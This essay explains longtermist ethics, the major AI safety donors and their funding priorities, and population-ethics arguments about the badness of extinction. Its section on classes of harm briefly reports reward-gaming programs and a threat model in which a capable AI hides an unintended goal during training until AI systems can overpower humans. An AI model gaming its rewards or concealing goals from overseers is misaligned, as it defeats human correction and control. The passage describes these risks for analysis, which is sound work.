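# Longtermist ethics and the priority of extinction over lesser AI harms in safety funding

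## Extinction, lesser AI harms and the donors who rank them

Artificial intelligence could do harm on scales ranging from a voice-cloning scam that empties one pensioner's bank account to, in the worst case, human extinction caused by a system that nobody can switch off. Donors to AI safety have to decide which of these harms to address, and much of the philanthropic money in the field has come from a small group of wealthy people and the funds they finance. Most of these donors rank human extinction and a permanent loss of human control as the top priorities, well above an AI disaster that humanity would survive and the damage AI systems do now. Several drew on longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority.

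### Four classes of harm

Extinction means that every human being dies. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, describes one way AI could cause it, starting in training. Developers score a system's outputs with a reward function and adjust the system until it scores well, but they find it very hard to write a function that captures what they want. One program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Another, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level, kept heading right after researchers moved the coin. Such failures have mattered little because developers could shut the systems down or retrain them. A far more capable system with an unintended goal would have reason to behave well in training and conceal that goal until AI systems together could defeat any human response. Shulman and Thornley call their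 estimates of this risk more speculative than those for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, because the weapons and pathogens already existed when they wrote and human-level general AI did not.

Permanent disempowerment means that people live on but lose control of their future for good. The scenario above can end this way, with AI systems running the world and humans as bystanders. A human seizure of power can also lead to permanent disempowerment. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a global totalitarian takeover that AI makes possible and nobody ever reverses.

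A non-existential catastrophe may kill millions or billions of people, but humanity can recover from it. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI model to help design a pathogen that kills a third of the world's population, and the survivors could rebuild over the following century. Alexander Berger (2025) noted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just described their models as approaching risk thresholds for helping people design biological weapons.

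Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and loss of work. In one kind of fraud, a criminal uses software to clone someone's voice from a short recording, then phones the person's parents to ask for money. Banks and police can count cases like this. But as Shulman and Thornley point out, no event has ever killed five billion people, so estimates of the risk of the largest disasters have to rest on near-misses, statistical models and trends.

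One technology can produce outcomes in several of these classes. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, in which the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. Surveillance is a present harm when an employer or a police force misuses it, and it could also make a dictatorship impossible to remove. Work against a lesser harm may therefore also reduce a greater one, which makes it harder to infer a donor's priorities from a list of grants.

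### "Existential" means irreversible

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period. Of the four classes, only extinction and permanent disempowerment are existential catastrophes.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) divides disasters into "endurable" ones, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with, and "terminal" ones, which annihilate their victims or cripple them irreversibly. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) refines this into a grid of scope, from a single person to all or almost all future generations, and severity, from barely noticeable to "crushing". The grid classes a risk as existential if it is crushing and affects nearly all future generations, with no minimum death toll.

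That sets what Shulman and Thornley call a "high bar". If humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, the event was not an existential catastrophe. They illustrate this with two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5% and the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at about 0.1%. If all of that existential risk comes from full-scale war, only about one such war in fifty would end in existential catastrophe. Yet Shulman and Thornley expect a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia to kill billions of people, mostly by famine, which could be more than every war in history combined.

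A loss of control over AI can count as an existential risk even if nobody dies. Bostrom listed four kinds of existential risk, including extinction. The other three are that humanity survives but never reaches the technological maturity it was capable of, reaches it in a badly and irremediably flawed form, or reaches it in good order but later ruins its prospects. His example of a flawed future is one in which unconscious machines replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy the wealth. He judged these failures to be of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, because each would destroy nearly all the value of the future.

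Forecasters often pool the two upper classes for the same reason. In a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI causes human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Ord's estimate for general AI, 10% over a century, likewise covers existential risk as a whole. Neither number includes AI disasters from which humanity would recover or shows how much of the risk involves anybody dying.

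Bostrom wrote of the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a wider category than *Homo sapiens*. Greaves argues that if a species or an AI with human-like intelligence and sentience took humanity's place, an impartial observer need not call it a catastrophe. Donors can be more partial to humans. The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, warn that AI could replace the human species entirely and add, "we don't want that".

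The other complication is that nobody can observe permanence. Someone who lived through an AI-backed totalitarian takeover might think it very likely to last for ever but, as Greaves notes, could not be certain. If the regime fell after eighty years, the takeover would not have been existential on a definition based only on what actually happens. Donors can only fund work against events that seem likely to be irreversible. To classify a grant, they have to forecast whether a loss of control would be permanent or long but temporary, and they never learn whether they were right.

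### Expected value and longtermism

Donors compare a likely small harm with an unlikely huge one by calculating expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Three imaginary grants of equal cost can serve as an example.

- The first saves 1,000 lives for certain.
- The second lowers by one in a million the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill five billion people and leave survivors who rebuild. It saves 5,000 lives in expectation (5 billion ÷ 1 million), although it will almost certainly turn out to have changed nothing.
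- The third lowers by one in a million the probability that AI kills all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. It saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

The extinction grant is worth only 1.6 times as much as the pandemic grant. Now suppose that another 80 billion people would live in later centuries, that the pandemic would not change that number, and that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death. The extinction grant is then worth 88,000 lives and the pandemic grant is still worth 5,000, so the ratio rises to 17.6. Longtermists usually work with future populations far larger than 80 billion, which makes the ratio larger still.

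A donor who counts only deaths would also score a bloodless takeover at zero. To rank permanent disempowerment anywhere near extinction, a donor has to value people's wellbeing or freedom, then multiply the loss per person by the number of people who would live under the new order. The total depends heavily on how bad their lives would be if the donor counts only the present generation, but even a moderate loss per person adds up to an enormous one over thousands of later generations.

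Longtermism is the moral view that takes later generations into account. Its strong version holds that effects on the long-run future matter most in the most important decisions. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley build the case on the factual claim that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future and the moral claim that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. In *Summary*, a digest of an earlier paper by Greaves and MacAskill, Thornley distinguishes an axiological version, about which actions have the most value, from a deontic version, about what people ought to do. Someone could accept that a gift to AI safety does more good than a gift to a hospital and still deny any duty to make it.

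The definition of longtermism does not include extinction. A longtermist might think that improving the institutions or values later generations inherit is the best way to help them, and many people fear extinction without having any view about the far future.

### The donors

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the largest of these donors by total giving. It has made its grants mainly through Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began working on AI safety in 2015 and has helped the couple give over $4 billion, which also covers malaria, farm animals, housing policy and many other causes. Other funders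 accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger, who runs the organisation.

Tallinn, one of the founding engineers of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its organisers say their mission is to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and they expect to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. About half of that is for a main track. Two smaller tracks have $2–4 million each, one for projects that stop AI from concentrating authority and the other for projects that use AI to empower the disempowered. Separate rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

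The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many of them to individuals and new projects, from 2017 until its managers decided to close it in 2026. It belonged to EA Funds, a part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The closing announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, describes the fund's remit as broadly longtermist and its recent work as mostly about AI risk. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, whose main purpose is to reduce global catastrophic risks.

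Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors and runs funds for them. Its staff directed over $50 million in 2025, and it offers donors of more than $100,000 access to a private Frontier AI Fund. It also ran a fund for the general public, which opened in August 2022. According to its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, Longview is closing this fund because its strength lies in advising major donors.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of the money for the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022. The team that launched it included MacAskill and its leader, Nick Beckstead, another philosopher who had argued for longtermism. The Future Fund (2022) aimed to improve "humanity's long-term prospects" and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. It shut down when FTX collapsed in November, after making around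 $100 million in grants, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry.

### Two questions about the ranking

The Future Fund's ranking of these harms is clearly linked to longtermist ethics. Two of its four team members had written the philosophy, and when a reader asked how the fund weighed economic growth against a particular existential risk such as AI, the team replied that its interest in neglected existential risks was "more robust", though growth also looked good "from a longtermist POV".

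The public record is less clear for Good Ventures. Berger quotes his co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that transformative AI could have "globally catastrophic consequences" through misuse or a major accident, and who gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within twenty years. Someone could make both claims without caring about distant generations. Coefficient Giving now measures the importance of a cause by how many individuals it affects and how deeply, which leaves open whether people not yet born count.

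A fund's name is weak evidence of its managers' moral views. Longview's public fund began as the Longtermism Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, and a fund named after AI has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they changed the name because the team had changed and the old fund's reputation rested on particular people's judgement, and they did not report a change of moral view.

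The other question is whether anyone can defend the ranking without longtermism, since another argument might support it just as well. Shulman and Thornley argue that the possible deaths of billions of people now alive are reason enough for governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if later generations count for nothing. If they are right, that justifies spending heavily to prevent AI catastrophe, but it doesn't by itself justify ranking extinction far above a catastrophe that humanity survives. In the comparison of imaginary grants, preventing extinction was worth 1.6 times as much as preventing the pandemic when only living people were counted.

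## The argument from the size of the future

The more people who would otherwise have lived later, the worse extinction is compared with a disaster that humanity survives. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people held the opposite view.

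Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. His claim depends on counting the future that extinction would prevent as well as the deaths. With today's eight billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors as well would add only 80 million deaths. But those survivors could rebuild civilisation, and extinction would rule that out. Parfit wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything up to now would fill a fraction of a second.

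### Seven premises

Parfit made a comparison but did no calculation. Bostrom quantified the loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Beckstead, a philosopher who later led the Future Fund, spelled out the moral assumptions in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Greaves and MacAskill added dollar costs in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Their combined argument for giving priority to existential risk runs as follows.

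1. *Empirical.* If no existential catastrophe happens, the expected number of people still to live is enormous beside the number alive now, and most of them will have good lives.
2. *Empirical.* Extinction or permanent disempowerment would destroy nearly all the value of that future, whereas humanity would recover from lesser disasters with most of it intact.
3. *Moral.* A good life is worth the same whenever someone lives it.
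4. *Moral.* It is good for additional happy people to exist, so their absence is a loss.
5. *Moral.* Each further good life adds as much value as the last, however many there have already been.
6. *Moral.* A gamble is worth its expected value, even when the probability of success is tiny.
7. *Empirical.* People can lower the probability of existential catastrophe by more than a vanishing amount, and a later catastrophe will not soon cancel the gain.

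The argument's conclusion is that a small cut in existential risk does more good than any benefit confined to people alive today, including the prevention of a disaster that humanity would survive.

The sixth premise is about rational choice more than ethics, but it belongs with the moral ones because no observation could settle it.

Only Bostrom drew this conclusion explicitly. Beckstead argued that what matters most is the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years, and survival is just one feature of that course. Greaves and MacAskill argued that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. They define the far future as beginning roughly a century after the decision.

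### How many people there could be

The lowest estimates assume that humanity never leaves the Earth. Bostrom supposed in 2013 that the planet could sustain a billion people at a time for the billion years it stays habitable, which gives 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. On that figure, Parfit's second step is more than a million times as large as his first. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious scenario has ten billion lives a century for a million years, roughly as long as a mammal species lasts, which gives 10¹⁴ lives. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have lived so far, so even the cautious scenario has a thousand times as many lives in the future as in the past.

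Settling space raises the estimates enormously. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could hold 10²³ people at once if each of its 10¹³ stars supported ten billion. Ten years later he estimated that the whole reachable universe could support 10³⁴ years of human life, or about 10³² lives, assuming that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. He called the assumptions debatable but thought that errors of a few orders of magnitude would hardly matter to a number so large.

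The highest estimates assume that most future people will be digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. Bostrom estimated how many minds one star could support by dividing the computing power it could supply by that of a human brain. He used the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for the star and 10¹⁷ for the brain, which gives 10²⁵ minds. He put the total for the reachable universe at 10⁵² lives or more. These estimates require that machines can be conscious, which Greaves and MacAskill think the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support.

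| Future | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological people | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital minds | – | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System, biological people | – | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital minds | – | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way, biological people | – | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | – | 10⁴⁵ |
| Reachable universe, biological people | 10³² | – |
| Reachable universe, digital minds | 10⁵² | – |

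Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a single galaxy could support ten thousand times as many future biological people as Bostrom estimates for the entire universe. Bostrom was looking for a lower bound and assumed that each habitable planet would be populated for only a billion years, while Greaves and MacAskill assumed that people would fill the galaxy to capacity for ten trillion years. Nobody has evidence that would decide between the two estimates.

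These figures are for particular scenarios, but the argument needs an expected number of future lives, which the largest scenarios dominate. Someone who gives biological settlement of the Milky Way only a 0.01% chance must still add 10³² lives to the expected total. Pessimism lowers the total much less, since even a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it. Newberry's overall estimate is about 10³⁰ lives, or about 10²⁸ for someone extremely pessimistic about the most expansive futures. Greaves and MacAskill chose 10²⁴ as their main figure, which they consider low. They also used 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ so that the case would not rest entirely on tiny probabilities of speculative futures.

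Beckstead counted years instead of people, which shows how much the estimate depends on settling space. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that humanity lasts a billion years below 1%. If it does, he gave at least a 1% chance that our descendants settle other stars and survive for 100 trillion years. Multiplying these figures gives 10 billion expected years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10,000 years of civilisation. Beckstead found this at least a hundred times better than making the present century go twice as well, which he regarded as a dramatic victory for ordinary good works.

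Almost all of those 10 billion years come from the one-in-ten-thousand chance of settling the stars. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years on Earth leaves 10 million expected years. The same cut in risk is then worth ten years, a tenth as much as doubling the value of this century.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described a similar worry in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If humanity carried on living on Earth for a long time, she said, "we're not convinced that's enough" to make existential risk the main priority, because people who survived this century's dangers would face more in the next, and the benefit of surviving would not last. Settling space strengthens the case for that priority by adding people and making civilisation much harder to destroy. The time of perils hypothesis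 concerns whether risk will fall that far.

### What the moral premises rule out

Beckstead gave names to four moral assumptions, which correspond to premises 3 to 6.

Beckstead's "Temporal Impartiality" rules out caring less about people simply because they live later. He borrowed an example from Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child eventually steps on it. With a discount rate of 5% a year, an injury in ten years' time counts as more than a hundred times worse than the same injury a century later. He found that absurd, and most moral philosophers agree. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38% of specialists in discounting endorsed a zero rate for wellbeing. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest positive rate defeats their argument. Discounting shrinks the value of distant lives exponentially, and the number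 of people cannot keep growing fast enough to make up for it.

"Additionality" is the claim that a period with people living good lives in it is better than an empty one. People who hold person-affecting views reject this on the grounds that nobody is worse off for never having been born. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that preventing extinction would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern" for someone who counts only existing people and expects none of them to live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. On those assumptions, extinction would cut perhaps forty years from each life. Beckstead allowed new lives to count for less than existing ones, but multiplying the future's value by a tenth, or even a thousandth, makes little difference when it starts out a hundred million times as valuable as the present century.

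The least familiar of the four is "Period Independence", the claim that the value of what happens in one period of history does not depend on what happens in the others. Beckstead defended it with a story in which world leaders decide to pay for a system to deflect asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from an inaccessible region of space planted life on Earth long ago, and that vast numbers of these people had wonderful lives. If extra good lives are worth less once there have been many, the leaders should now care less about deflecting asteroids, which Beckstead thought plainly unreasonable. His opponents can reply that value can have a ceiling that does not depend on remote aliens, for example one that counts only people in our own civilisation. Beckstead went on to spend a chapter on views of this sort.

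"Risk Neutrality" matters because any one grant will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. A donor who treats very small probabilities as zero can accept everything else in the argument and still give the money to a hospital. Bostrom noted that extremely small chances pose unresolved problems for theories that add up value, and Beckstead devoted two chapters to these problems without solving them.

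In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of his dissertation, Beckstead wrote that if these conditions are significantly relaxed, the far future matters much less and priorities such as health in developing countries become more pressing. Greaves and MacAskill think strong longtermism can hold without the total view, but they then defend it by appealing to AI takeovers and dictatorships that leave a large population alive. They accept that the case for preventing extinction may need a controversial population ethics.

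### A basis point against malaria nets

A donor comparing existential risk reduction with ordinary charity needs to know how much the reduction costs. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century is 0.1% or more, well below the 1–10% they found in expert surveys. They then judged that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Together, these figures imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, so lowering it by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs at most $10 billion. They acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence exists for these numbers.

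Their alternative was insecticide-treated bednets, which prevented a malaria death for about $4,000 according to GiveWell's figures at the time. They assumed that the cost per life would stay the same if $10 billion were spent, which would save 2.5 million lives. One basis point saves, in expectation, the number of lives at stake divided by 10,000.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by one basis point | Compared with nets |
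|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 800,000 | about a third as many |
| 10¹⁶ (a long future on Earth) | 1 trillion | 400,000 times as many |
| 10³⁰ (Newberry's estimate) | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹ times as many |

Bed nets do better if only people alive today count. The two options break even at 25 billion lives, which is everyone alive today plus another 17 billion people, or about two full replacements of the world's population. At this price, the argument can favor reducing extinction risk over bed nets without assuming space settlement or digital minds.

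The largest population estimates matter more if AI safety work is less effective than assumed. If it is a million times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill supposed, the break-even point rises to 2.5 × 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom's estimate for a future confined to Earth then falls short, so the argument depends on space settlement or digital minds. Newberry's estimate of 10³⁰ is still far above the break-even point. For a donor who believes the largest estimates, how well a grant works hardly matters, as long as it is slightly more likely to help than to backfire.

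Greaves and MacAskill also estimated how many lives $100 would save in expectation in an Earth-bound future of 10¹⁴ lives, the smallest future they considered. Spending it on AI safety would save 100 lives, compared with 0.025 for malaria nets, 0.02 for health systems to prevent pandemics, and 0.00003 for searching for the remaining large asteroids. AI was therefore the only one of the three dangers on which spending would save more lives than nets. The AI estimate was also the only one based on judgement alone, whereas the asteroid estimate started from a published figure for the risk of an impact and a projected cost of finding the remaining asteroids.

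Greaves and MacAskill also tested a more pessimistic set of numbers. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion of safety spending removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 saves an expected thousandth of a life, far less than the same amount spent on bed nets. They called this combination of beliefs unreasonable but admitted that the point is contentious.

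All of these figures also describe the next dollar at 2021 levels of spending. Greaves and MacAskill say that Open Philanthropy was then the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year on it. They were not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney likewise say in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

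### Maxipok

Bostrom's 2003 paper began with the loss from delaying space settlement. If settled galaxies could hold trillions of happy people, each year of delay wastes potential lives, and he calculated that each second loses more than ten trillion of them, even without digital minds. Bostrom argued that utilitarians should still put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, although the loss from delay seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing anyone does now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because 1% of a billion years is 10 million. He therefore simplified the utilitarian's goal to "Minimize existential risk!" According to the EA Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, later writers usually apply the phrase to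 the loss from extinction, not the loss from delay.

Maxipok is Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impartial concern for humanity. In his 2013 wording, the rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

A little algebra shows how the rule follows. Let *N* be the value of everything that happens this century, *F* the value of everything afterwards if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and *P* the probability that it does. The expected value of the whole of history from now on is roughly

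*N* + *P* × *F*.

Suppose that *N* is the value of eight billion lives and *F* the value of 10¹⁶ lives. *F* is then 1.25 million times *N*, and adding one basis point to *P* is worth 125 times *N*. No improvement to the present century could plausibly match that, so the decision can ignore *N*. If nobody can do much about *F* either, only *P* is left to maximise.

That last condition is an eighth premise, partly empirical and partly moral, and Bostrom's Maxipok rule fails without it. For this reason, Beckstead denied that Maxipok follows from his own argument. A lasting change in values or social norms might make the whole future 1% or 0.1% better without preventing any catastrophe, and it might be easier to achieve than preventing one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that Maxipok holds only if nearly all likely futures are either almost worthless or very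 good.

Bostrom recommended Maxipok as a rule of thumb for setting priorities, not as an absolute rule. He wrote that there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe, but that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away" on less effective projects. Even as a rule of thumb, Maxipok ranks AI harms starkly. Extinction and permanent disempowerment count as failures, while a pandemic that kills five billion people and a voice-cloning scam that cheats one pensioner both count as OK outcomes if humanity's long-term prospects survive. A donor who follows Maxipok therefore has reason to prevent the pandemic or the scam only so far as doing so makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

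## What population ethics says about extinction

Preventing extinction can be as valuable as saving trillions of lives only if something is lost when people who could have lived later never exist. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, includes several rival views on whether anything is lost.

Deaths alone do not explain why many people see extinction as a special kind of tragedy. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that others will outlive them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the condition that follows. Nearly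 everyone agrees that suffering and early death make the process bad, but people disagree about whether the condition itself is bad.

A painless extinction isolates that disagreement. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, everyone alive enjoys a full and comfortable life, and the last person dies in about 120 years. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, a utilitarian writing in the 1960s, saw nothing bad in it.

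### Totals, averages and critical levels

Let *N* be the number of people who ever live, including everyone in the past, and *W* their average lifetime wellbeing, where a life is worth living if its wellbeing is above zero. The formulas below follow Greaves's *Population axiology*.

| Theory | Value of an outcome | When painless extinction is worse than survival |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | *N* × *W* | Later lives would be worth living on average |
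| Average view | *W* | Later people would be better off than the average person before them |
| Variable value view | *W* × *g*(*N*), where *g* rises towards a ceiling | Close to the average view once very many people have lived |
| Critical-level view | *N* × (*W* − *α*) | Later people's average wellbeing would be above *α* |

Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far at an average wellbeing of 10, that another 900 billion will live if people go on having children, and that the critical level *α* is 8. If the later people would live at level 12, painless extinction would be worse than survival on the total, average and critical-level views. If they would live at level 5, extinction would still be worse on the total view, because it would forgo 4,500 billion units of wellbeing. But it would be better on the other two views, even though every later life would be worth living, because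 survival would lower the average from 10 to 5.5 and subtract 2,700 billion units on the critical-level view.

On the total view, extinction is worse the larger and happier the future it prevents. The view's best-known difficulty is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people at wellbeing level 100 have a total wellbeing of one trillion, so on this view a world of 1.1 trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, is better. It follows that losing a long enough future of drab lives to extinction would be worse than losing a short and splendid one.

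Parfit also showed that the repugnant conclusion is hard to avoid, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* retraces his argument. The first step adds ten billion people at level 50 to a population of ten billion at level 100, harming nobody. That doesn't seem to make things worse. The second step puts all twenty billion at level 80, which raises the average from 75 and removes the inequality, so it seems to be an improvement. Twenty billion people at 80 are then better than ten billion at 100, and repeating the steps leads to the conclusion that a vastly larger population at level 1 is better still. Philosophers have since drawn up various short lists of attractive conditions and proved, for each list, that no theory can meet every condition on it. In every such proof that Greaves surveyed, one condition is that a theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion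 or something close to it, and the total view meets all the others. Some philosophers therefore accept the conclusion and argue that human intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable.

Even on the total view, extinction is bad only if the future would be good. Mogensen counts animals as well as people, and some writers think the suffering humans inflict on animals is enough reason to take the case for extinction seriously. In the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

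The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies what Greaves calls the sadistic conclusion. It can be better to add a few people in torment than many people with good but below-average lives, because adding the larger group can lower the average more. The average view also makes the badness of extinction depend on how well people lived in the Stone Age, which seems irrelevant to whether anyone should have children now.

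Variable value views resemble the total view when few people have lived and the average view when many have. Because *g* has an upper limit, so does the value of a future in which everyone lives at a given level of welfare, however many people it contains. This contradicts the fifth premise of the argument from the size of the future, that each additional good life adds as much value as the last.

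These theories may not escape the pull of large numbers after all. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that the average view converges on a critical-level view if there is a large enough "background population" that our choices do not affect. Suppose that population has *Z* members at an average level of *b*. Adding *n* people at level *w* changes the average by

*n* × (*w* − *b*) ÷ (*Z* + *n*).

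When *Z* is far larger than *n*, this is almost exactly proportional to *n* × (*w* − *b*), which is the critical-level formula with *b* as the critical level. Doubling the number of future people then about doubles how much their existence matters. Human survival raises the average if the background consists mostly of animals with poor lives, because *b* is then low, but it might lower the average if the background consists of flourishing aliens.

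Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion as Parfit first stated it, because lives barely worth living fall below the critical level *α* and count against an outcome. As Parfit (2016) noted, they still imply a weaker form, in which a vast population just above the critical level is better than a smaller one with superb lives. They also face the sadistic conclusion. With *α* at 8, adding 1,000 people at level 5 subtracts 3,000 units, while adding 100 people at level −10 subtracts only 1,800, so on these views it is better to create the hundred miserable people than the thousand reasonably happy ones. Raising *α* makes this problem worse, and lowering it brings back the repugnant conclusion. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* also discusses a variant that replaces the single level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes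 the population neither better nor worse than before, nor equally good. If all future lives fell in that range, painless extinction would be incommensurable with survival.

### Person-affecting views

Narveson summed up the opposing outlook in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Nobody is worse off for never having been born, so on this view painless extinction is no loss, while violent extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills.

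The view fits how people think about having children. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of a couple who remain childless because they expect their own lives to go better that way. Few people think the happiness a child would have had gives the couple even a slight moral reason to have one.

This intuition is hard to turn into a theory, because one has to specify whose wellbeing counts. If only people alive now count, it is no better for everyone born later to live in bliss than in agony. If only people who actually exist at some time count, whether extinction is worse than survival depends on whether it happens. If humanity survives, later people exist and their good lives make survival better, but if it dies out, those people never exist and nothing was lost. Greaves considers this dependence deeply problematic, because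 which outcome is better should not depend on which one happens.

Another version minimises harm. It defines the harm to a person in an outcome as the gap between their wellbeing in that outcome and the highest wellbeing they could have had under any available option. Someone who never exists suffers no harm. Suppose humanity can die out painlessly, continue with future people at wellbeing level 10, or continue with the same future people at level 12. Each person at level 10 suffers a harm of 2, while painless extinction harms nobody, so this version ranks extinction above the level 10 future, even though the people in that future would be happy.

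All these versions run into the non-identity problem. Large social changes alter who meets whom and when they conceive children, so within a few generations entirely different people are alive than would otherwise have been. A government might choose an energy policy that leaves people two centuries later with hard lives that are still worth living, when a different policy would have led to other, much happier people. The chosen policy makes nobody worse off, because the people living those hard lives would not otherwise have existed. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to object on their behalf, yet the policy seems plainly bad.

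The same problem affects permanent disempowerment. If an AI system took control in 2040, almost no one living under it in 2240 would have existed without the takeover. A donor with a strict person-affecting view would count the harm to people who were already alive or would have been born anyway, but would not count a mediocre life in 2240 as a harm. Greaves and MacAskill try to defend strong longtermism by pointing to takeovers that leave a large population alive. Their defence therefore requires a view that can compare different groups of future people, even if it places no value on making the population larger.

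### Does the asymmetry make extinction welcome?

Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create someone whose life will be unrelieved agony. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, and critics object that it makes extinction desirable. Among the billions of people still to come, some will have lives not worth living. If their misery counts against survival and other people's happiness doesn't count in its favor, it would be better if nobody had children.

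Mogensen thinks this objection fails because it assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. Compare three outcomes:

- One person lives, at level 5.
- The same person lives at level 5, and two others live at level 1.
- The same person lives at level 5, and the two others live at levels −1 and 5.

On the asymmetry, the population of one is not better than the population with two extra people at level 1, since both extra people have lives worth living. It is plausible that having the two extra people at −1 and 5 is better than having both at 1, because one person gains far more than the other loses. If the population of one were better than the outcome with people at −1 and 5, it would also be better than the outcome with both at 1, which contradicts the asymmetry. So adding a miserable life along with a happy one need not make things worse. Broome called this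 neutrality "greedy" because a neutral addition combined with a bad one can leave things no worse overall.

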